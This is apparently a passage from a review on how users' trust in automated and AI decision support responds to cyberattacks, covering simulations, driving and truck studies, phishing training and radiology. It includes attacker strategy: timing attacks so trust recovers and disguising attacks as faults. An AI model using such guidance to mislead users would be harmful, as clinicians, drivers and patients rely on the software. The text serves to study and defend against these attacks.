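If trust falls after an attack and later recovers, an attacker can time attacks to exploit this. Fan and colleagues argue that frequent attacks eventually have no effect on users' decisions, because users stop following the software once they see enough errors. An attacker who lets the software work properly for a while may be able to influence them again.

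They describe this with a reliance score that changes after every task:

**new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × how well the software just did**

The user follows the software when the score is above a threshold and decides for herself when it is below. The weight α sets how slowly her trust changes.

For example, suppose a doctor starts with a score of 0.8, her threshold is 0.7 and α is 0.5. A good answer from her program counts as 0.9 and a bad one as 0.3. If an attacker corrupts the answer on her first patient, her score falls to 0.55, so she diagnoses the second patient herself. She sees that the program got the second patient right, so her score rises to about 0.73 and she follows the program again from the third patient on. An attacker who corrupts the first two answers therefore misleads her only once, because she isn't following the program for the second patient, while one who corrupts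 the first and the tenth misleads her twice.

In Fan and colleagues' simulation of ten tasks, the attacker did the most damage by attacking twice, and further attacks didn't help. The two attacks worked best when they were far apart.

The best time for a single attack depends on whether the user or the software is more accurate. The next table applies Fan and colleagues' formulas to a sequence of ten decisions by a user who is right 90% of the time. It assumes that an attack always causes an error and that a user who loses trust works alone for the rest of the sequence. The simulation used software that is right 80% of the time, and the last column adds a more accurate program for comparison.

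| Timing of the attack | Expected errors in ten decisions, software right 80% of the time | Expected errors in ten decisions, software right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| On the first decision | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| On the last decision | 2.8 | 1.45 |

With the weaker software, an early attack leaves the user slightly better off than no attack, because she stops following a program that makes worse decisions than she does, so the attacker would do better to wait. An early attack does more harm with the better software, because it drives her away from a program that would have helped her with the other nine decisions. An attacker who wants to hurt a hospital with good software may therefore prefer an attack that everybody notices.

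The evidence for all this comes from a simulation with no human participants. Fan and colleagues chose the rule by which simulated users gain and lose trust, and assumed that the attacker knows it completely. They also assumed that an attack can't mislead the user's own judgment, which would be false for a forged scan. They had few studies of people to draw on. When they searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, they found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

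Some experiments on people fit part of the argument. In the navigation study, participants assumed the lost GPS signal was a familiar fault and followed the directions again once the signal returned. If Lim and colleagues' result holds more widely, people who know they have been attacked regain trust more slowly. An attacker who wants to attack again would then do best to make the first attack look like a fault.

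### When lost trust costs more than the attack

Users are right to lose trust in a system when they would now do better without it. Suppose a program is right 95% of the time, a doctor working alone is right 90% of the time, and the program has a 70% chance of getting an altered case wrong. If an attacker alters one case in 1,000, the program is still right almost 95% of the time, and the doctor should keep using it. If the attacker alters more than about 8% of cases, the program becomes less accurate than the doctor, and she should work alone until someone has dealt with the attack.

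A user who discovers one corrupted answer can't tell whether it was the only one, so switching the program off for a day while the hospital investigates may be wise even if it later proves unnecessary.

If she never switches the program back on, the harm from her lost trust keeps growing. One successful attack on the program adds about one error. Working alone adds one error for every 20 patients, because she is right 90% of the time instead of 95%. After about 20 patients, her lost trust has caused as much harm as the attack, and after 1,000 patients it has caused about 50 extra errors.

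In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than the standard group. If a similar program dropped its software after an attack and returned to the standard results, it would find about 14 fewer cancers among the next 10,000 women. If the attacker had altered only three scans, most of the harm would come from the decision to drop the software. Some of those 14 cancers might have been found later without endangering the patient, so the number isn't a count of deaths.

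Distrusting the software also does not help if the attacker has changed the evidence the clinician uses herself, for example by erasing a tumor from a scan. A radiologist who starts to doubt the scans as well may wrongly reject genuine ones, as some did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

What a passenger loses when she stops trusting robotaxis depends on how she travels instead. Taking a train may only add some time, but driving home exhausted after a party may be more dangerous than riding in the robotaxi, even with a small chance of another attack. Neither Alam's study nor the experiments by Marcinkiewicz and colleagues asked participants how they would travel instead of using the self-driving car, so a lower intention to ride can't show whether people would be safer.

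## What warnings and security training change

Users who know which part of a system has failed can keep using the rest instead of giving up on all of it. A warning can identify the failed part during an attack, and training can teach users beforehand what to do. Both have a drawback, because attacks are rare and people who expect them will sometimes see one where there is none.

### What a warning has to tell the user

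The drivers who saw a ransom message in the experiment by Payre and colleagues knew that something was wrong, but some couldn't tell whether the problem went beyond the touchscreen, and the screen gave no instructions for driving. A useful warning covers what is wrong, how far the problem extends and what to do. The words "cyberattack detected" would be accurate but wouldn't much help a driver with a falsified speedometer or a nurse with a falsified heart rate reading. The driver's warning might instead read: "Speed display unreliable. Steering and brakes working. Match the traffic and leave at the next exit." The patient monitor could warn the nurse that the heart rate may be false and that she should take the pulse by hand.

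The speedometer warning has 16 words, which take about four seconds to read. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 120 meters in that time, so in an emergency the instruction should come first. If the detector can't establish how far the intruder has got, the message should leave out the reassurance about the brakes.

An attacker who controls the touchscreen can also hide a warning or display a false one. If drivers learn to stop for every warning, the attacker can choose where they stop. A separate light or speaker, connected only to the detector, would be harder to misuse.

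### Why most warnings would be false

Suppose an attacker interferes with one drive in 10,000. A detector in the car catches 95% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1% of normal drives. The table shows what happens over a million drives.

| Kind of drive | Number of drives | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 95 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Fewer than one in 100 of the warnings are genuine (95 of 10,094). Someone who drives twice a day would get about seven false warnings a year and face a real attack about once every 14 years.

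A detector that caught every attack would raise the share of warnings that are genuine only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms helps far more. For half the warnings to be genuine, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about one in 10,500 normal drives. One way to get close is to warn the driver only when two detectors agree. If each performs as above and their errors are independent, about 47% of warnings are genuine, but the car misses about 10% of attacks instead of 5%.

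A warning that is usually false can still deserve a response if the response itself does little harm. Suppose an attack does 5,000 units of harm if the driver does nothing. After a warning from the single detector, the expected harm is about 47 units. Watching the road closely for a few minutes is sensible if the effort counts as 1 unit of harm, but stopping on the shoulder of a motorway isn't if the delay and the risk of a collision there come to 100 units. When two detectors agree, the expected harm is about 2,400 units and the driver should stop. The instruction in the warning should therefore depend on how reliable the warning is.

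Drivers will notice when seven warnings in a row turn out to be false, even though they won't calculate the false alarm rate. *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack* (Lanigan, 2025) points out that people are unlikely to change their behavior if the precaution is a greater burden to them than the threat.

### Warnings in a driving simulator

In *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems*, Wang, Parker and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 32 drivers aged 18 to 26 to four groups of eight. One group got training, one got warnings, one got both and one got neither.

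Participants drove a simulated car on a rural road with a 35 mph speed limit, first without incident and then on three drives with one attack each. Everyone did the drives in the same order. In the first attack, a siren sounded with no emergency vehicle nearby. In the second, the check-engine and airbag lights flashed on and off, and in the third, the car weaved between lanes by itself.

The warnings combined a symbol on the dashboard with a spoken message. After the siren and the dashboard lights, the message was "Your comfort and convenience might be impacted. Distraction might be caused." After the lane changes, it was "Your safety is compromised. Slow down and prepare to pull over." Neither message told drivers that the car was under attack or which part the attacker had reached. The warnings came about five seconds after each attack began, but the attacks lasted only two to four seconds.

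The table shows how much average speed fell after each attack, in miles per hour. Each column combines two groups, so the drivers "with training" include those who also got warnings.

| Attack | Without training | With training | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siren | 7.6 | 12.9 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| Dashboard lights | 0.9 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Lane changes | 9.8 | 14.7 | 9.4 | 15.4 |

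Warnings made a statistically significant difference to the drop in speed only after the lane changes, the one case in which the message told drivers what to do. Warnings may need an instruction to work, but the lane changes were also the most alarming attack and came last, either of which could explain the result instead. The reported statistics suggest that the analysis of that drive included only about 22 of the 32 drivers.

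The vague message may even have reassured people. Among untrained drivers, those who heard it after the siren braked hard about half as much as those who heard no message. This could be good, since no ambulance was coming, but a message about comfort would be bad to hear if the siren were the start of something worse.

Parker, Zhang and colleagues found in an earlier paper, which seems to draw on the same experiment, that drivers were likely to look at the warnings but didn't necessarily act on them. This was a best case for warnings, since every one was genuine and the drivers hadn't had a year to learn to ignore them.

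### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

Clinicians are less likely than drivers to get a warning, because medical software seldom detects its own errors. But the software can show how it reached an answer and estimate how likely that answer is to be correct, which might help a doctor decide what to check.

Explanations have a mixed record. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment on respiratory failure, explanations that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model reduced the harm from biased predictions only from 11.3 to 9.1 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the answer easier to check.

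The two results are compatible if an explanation helps only when it gives the user something she can check quickly. If a dosing program displays the weight it used, a doctor can see that 110 kg is wrong for her patient. She would catch the error whether the record had been falsified or mistyped. A colored patch on an X-ray shows her which area influenced the model's output, but she still has to work out whether the output is right.

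Displaying uncertainty can direct her attention to the right cases. In the dosing example, the program gets 5% of doses and 5% of follow-up dates wrong. Suppose it marks 100 of every 1,000 outputs as doubtful, including 30 of the 50 wrong ones. A marked output is then wrong 30% of the time, and an unmarked one about 2% of the time. Checking a marked follow-up date averts 0.3 × 0.6 × 50 = 9 units of harm for 5 units of effort, so marked dates are now worth checking. For the blood thinner, checking an unmarked dose still averts about 13 units of harm, so she should keep checking every dose, although she will be tempted to skip the unmarked ones.

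People don't always make good use of information about an AI's confidence. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, people predicted strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Seeing the AI's confidence brought their trust closer to its reliability but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. A doctor who knows things the software doesn't might benefit more from the same display.

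A displayed confidence score also doesn't help against an attacker who can make a wrong answer look certain.

### What training can teach

Security training can raise general awareness, so that a nurse knows someone could tamper with a monitor. It can teach her to recognize a particular attack, such as an email that imitates the hospital's login page. Or it can give her a practiced response, such as taking the pulse by hand whenever the monitor's reading doesn't match the patient's condition.

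Security awareness and the ability to respond safely don't always go together. A nurse who takes a patient's pulse by hand when a monitor's reading looks wrong may believe that the monitor is just broken, while a colleague who has had an hour of training on hospital hacking may not know what to do. A course that improves scores on a security quiz has raised awareness, but the scores are poor evidence that anyone will act differently.

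### Truck drivers who knew an attack might come

Lanigan separated awareness from response in a study on a real road. Fifty people drove a 26,000-pound truck, about the size of a large rental moving truck, along a 20-mile route near Fort Collins, Colorado. Nineteen were professionals, including truckers and firefighters. The participants had heard the study was about identifying drivers by their driving style.

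About halfway through the drive, a researcher in the passenger seat secretly started an attack on the dashboard. The speedometer and engine-speed needles dropped to zero, all the warning lights came on, and an alarm beeped twice a second. The steering and brakes still worked normally. The attack ended after 60 seconds, or shortly after the driver stopped.

Some drivers had heard nothing about attacks beforehand. Others knew an attack was possible but got no advice. The rest knew this and had also seen a three-step protocol: check surroundings, slow down, and pull over.

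| What drivers knew | Ordinary drivers who stopped | Professionals who stopped | Average distance during the attack, ordinary drivers | Average distance, professionals | Average time to release the accelerator, all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 11 | 5 of 6 | 828 m | 520 m | 30 seconds |
| An attack was possible | 3 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 674 m | 312 m | 16 seconds |
| An attack was possible, and how to respond | 10 of 10 | 7 of 7 | 224 m | 254 m | 7.5 seconds |

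Awareness alone did little to make ordinary drivers stop, and the difference between one in 11 and three in ten could easily be chance. Drivers who had only been told about the attack may have been sure they were seeing it but not known whether to do anything. Adding the three steps made a difference that is unlikely to be chance, although with ten drivers the true share who would stop could be as low as about 70%.

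Five of the six professionals who knew nothing about attacks still responded safely to one by stopping, presumably because they had learned what to do when a truck's instruments fail.

Three features of the study weaken these results somewhat. The 17 drivers with the protocol had read an instruction to pull over earlier in the same session, so their perfect record partly shows that they followed instructions. Lanigan also filled the uninformed group first and randomly assigned only the later participants, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Finally, a researcher sat calmly next to each driver while the dashboard lit up, and an uninformed driver could well have taken that as a sign that nothing was seriously wrong.

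Even the drivers with the protocol took 7.5 seconds on average to release the accelerator. At 40 mph, a truck covers more than 130 meters in that time. That delay is acceptable when only the instruments have failed, but it would be far too slow if the truck were steering into oncoming traffic.

### Trained drivers brake but may not look

Wang and colleagues gave the drivers in their study 10 to 15 minutes of security training. It consisted of 12 slides on real incidents, why cars are vulnerable and what to do in an attack, followed by five test questions, such as what to do if the car changes lanes by itself. The training used a method called 3M, for mistake, mitigation and mastery, in which learners make errors in a scenario, find out how to avoid them and then get it right.

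Trained drivers slowed down more than untrained drivers after all three attacks, but the difference was statistically significant only for the dashboard lights, to which untrained drivers hardly reacted. Trained drivers also scored 1.7 to 4 times as high as untrained drivers on the study's measure of hard braking.

Trained drivers also seem to have looked around less. The researchers counted how often drivers checked a mirror or changed the number of hands on the wheel. After the siren, untrained drivers did this about eight times on average and trained drivers fewer than five times. After the lane changes, the averages were 5.2 and 1.8. The slides had taught drivers to check their surroundings and slow down, but drivers apparently remembered only to slow down. A driver who brakes hard without looking in the mirror may avoid the crash the attacker intended but cause one with the car behind.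 Ban and Jeon credit the training in this study with more frequent visual scanning, but the study's counts were lower for trained drivers.

A newer experiment had more encouraging results on where drivers look. Petkac (2026) randomly assigned people to 3M training or a placebo program for *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, a master's thesis at Old Dominion University. Participants then supervised automated driving in a simulator and faced three types of attack, which the thesis calls behavioral, informational and system hacking. Trained drivers looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the vehicle more steadily.

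The placebo makes the comparison fairer because both groups sat through a program and could expect the researchers to be interested in the result. The thesis reasonably takes the eye movements as a sign of better situation awareness. But people can look at something without understanding it, as some of Ban and Jeon's participants may have done.

Drivers may learn from practice even without slides. Ban and Jeon describe the experiment by Louw and colleagues, in which the automation repeatedly switched off without an alarm. At first, drivers stared at the instruments. After more failures, they spent less time looking at them and spread their attention over the road. If attacks can be rehearsed in the same way, a few surprise attacks in a simulator might teach drivers more than a description would.

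No driving study seems to have shown that the benefit of training lasts beyond the session. Wang and colleagues ran their attacks straight after the training and state that they didn't examine effects over time. A driver trained when buying a car might not face an attack until years later.

### Phishing training at a hospital

The best test of security training in health care concerns *phishing* emails, which trick people into revealing a password or installing malicious software. An intruder who gets into a hospital this way may be able to reach its records and scans. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analyzed eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health in 2023.

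The hospital randomly assigned staff to one of five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link in a fake email saw a training page. The page was either a text or an interactive exercise, and its advice was either general or specific to the email. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The content of the email mattered much more. For a fake notice about a login, 3.4% of the control group clicked, compared with about 1% of the trained groups. For a fake change to the vacation policy, 31% of the control group and 30% to 32% of each trained group clicked.

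An attacker often needs only one click. If an attacker emails 50 people who each independently have a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%. Training that lowers each person's chance to 8.3% reduces the chance of at least one click only to 98.7%. Over the eight months, 56% of the staff clicked at least once.

The training may have failed partly because people barely looked at it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than a quarter of them. Staff who completed interactive sessions were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Staff who completed more static sessions did worse afterward.

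The hospital also requires annual security training, which people can't close after ten seconds. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently someone had trained and whether they clicked. Those who were overdue did about as badly as those who had finished within the past month. Since everyone had to take the course, this doesn't show how people who had never taken it would do, but it is evidence against a large benefit that fades over time.

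Other studies suggest that knowledge fades. Ho and colleagues cite research in which scores on security quizzes rose after training and fell back within four or five months, and one study in which the gain disappeared after a month. They also describe an experiment in which emails that only warned staff of consequences for failing worked as well as training. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the reminder, which was less than an hour old in Lanigan's experiment.

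UC San Diego Health responded by expanding in-person sessions for specific departments, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing How Health Systems Can Re Evaluate Employee Security Training* (2025). These sessions could hold people's attention better than a web page, but testing them would also require a control group. Otherwise, if people clicked less in a month when the fake emails were easy to spot, the training would look successful.

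### Rehearsing with a hacked device

Clinicians already rehearse rare emergencies with mannequins and actors, so they could also rehearse responding to a hacked pump. The exercises by Dameff and colleagues showed clinicians failing to recognize compromised devices, but they are much weaker evidence that practice corrects this. No published trial seems to have tested whether clinicians who do such an exercise respond better to the next compromised device than colleagues who don't.

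An exercise could teach clinicians steps that work whether a device is faulty or under attack, such as disconnecting a suspect pump or taking a reading by hand. Clinicians would practice these steps whenever a device failed, even if they never encountered an attack. They are more likely to forget steps that matter mainly in an attack, such as keeping the device as evidence and telling the security team.

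### What training costs in false suspicion

Training can make people better at telling attacks from ordinary events, or it can just make them more suspicious. Lanigan uses *signal detection theory*, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, to explain why a driver who expects an attack may blame a hacker when the check-engine light comes on only because the truck is due for maintenance.

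An experiment in which every participant faces an attack can't show whether security training helps drivers tell attacks from ordinary faults or mostly makes them quicker to blame an attack. Suppose untrained drivers blame an attack for 30% of the problems caused by attacks and 10% of those caused by ordinary faults. After one course, the figures are 60% and 10%, so drivers have become better at telling the two apart. After another, they are 60% and 40%, so drivers have mostly become quicker to blame an attack. The experiment would give both courses the same score because it would measure only the first figure.

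Neither driving experiment gave trained drivers an ordinary fault to deal with, so neither shows whether training makes drivers mistake faults for attacks. All 50 drivers in Lanigan's experiment faced an attack, and Wang and colleagues ran their only drive without an attack before the training. Ho and colleagues counted clicks on simulated phishing emails but did not count how often staff ignored genuine emails, such as a notice of a real change to the vacation policy. Among the training experiments, false suspicion was measured most clearly in radiologists. After they practiced on altered mammograms, their false rejections rose by more than their correct detections.

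For a driver, the harm from false suspicion depends on how he acts on it. If dashboards fail by themselves on one drive in 2,000 and attackers cause the same symptoms on one drive in 10,000, a driver who always blames an attacker will be wrong five times out of six. Pulling over is still the right response to a dead dashboard, whatever the cause. False suspicion does little harm under the three-step protocol because the driver can follow it without diagnosing the problem. It would do more harm if drivers were taught to distrust every odd-looking road sign.

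### Whether to train users or relieve them

Wang and colleagues argue that no single technical solution can cover every attack on a car, because attacks are so varied and unpredictable. Training users helps fill this gap, because a person who knows how to slow down and pull over can respond even to attacks that the car's designers never thought of. Training is also easy to provide, since the protocol fits on a card and worked for people who had never driven a truck before.

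However, training relies most heavily on people in situations where they can do little to help. The truck drivers who knew exactly what to do needed 7.5 seconds, while a dirty patch on the road can move a car out of its lane in about one second. Training cannot help a radiologist see a tumor that is no longer in the image. Even where training can help, it has to work on nearly everyone, since one careless click can let an intruder in. Ho and colleagues conclude that phishing training in its common forms is unlikely to be worth its cost. A login that also requires a physical security key protects an account with a stolen password, whether or not its owner learned from the training, because the key responds only to the genuine website.

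The objection seems right for attacks that leave no time to act or no visible trace. It is much weaker when a dashboard goes dead or a monitor's readings don't match the patient's condition, because the user can see that something is wrong and has minutes to respond.

One technical alternative is redundancy, which means comparing the same information from separate sources. A car can compare its satellite position with the distance measured from its wheel rotations, much as two participants in the navigation experiment compared the app with the street signs. The comparison fails if both sources depend on the same altered evidence, as when the radiologists and the lung cancer model agreed about forged scans.

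Another option is to have the car stop by itself. This needs a simple backup controller that can brake and hold the lane even if an intruder has taken over the main computer. False alarms would still be a problem. In a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each make ten trips a day, a detector that gave a false alarm on 1% of trips would cause about 100 needless stops a day, some of them in traffic. An attacker who learned how to trigger the detector could stop the whole fleet. Automatic stopping therefore needs a much better detector than a warning does, because passengers can't ignore a needless stop the way a driver can ignore a false warning.

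Hospitals can use independent second readings, but the independence matters more than the number of readers. Without the AI's prompts, readers in the British eye-tracking study found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, and with the prompts they found 39%. If two readers' errors were independent, two people using the prompts would together find about 63% of these cancers, which is fewer than one person would find without them. Two people reading without the prompts would find about 92%. Real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so pairs would do somewhat worse.

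This protection takes up radiologists' time, some of which AI support was supposed to save. A hospital could have one reader finish before the software's marks appear and let the other use them from the start. That would preserve one opinion the software hasn't influenced, but if an attacker has altered the scan itself, both readers will see the same false image.
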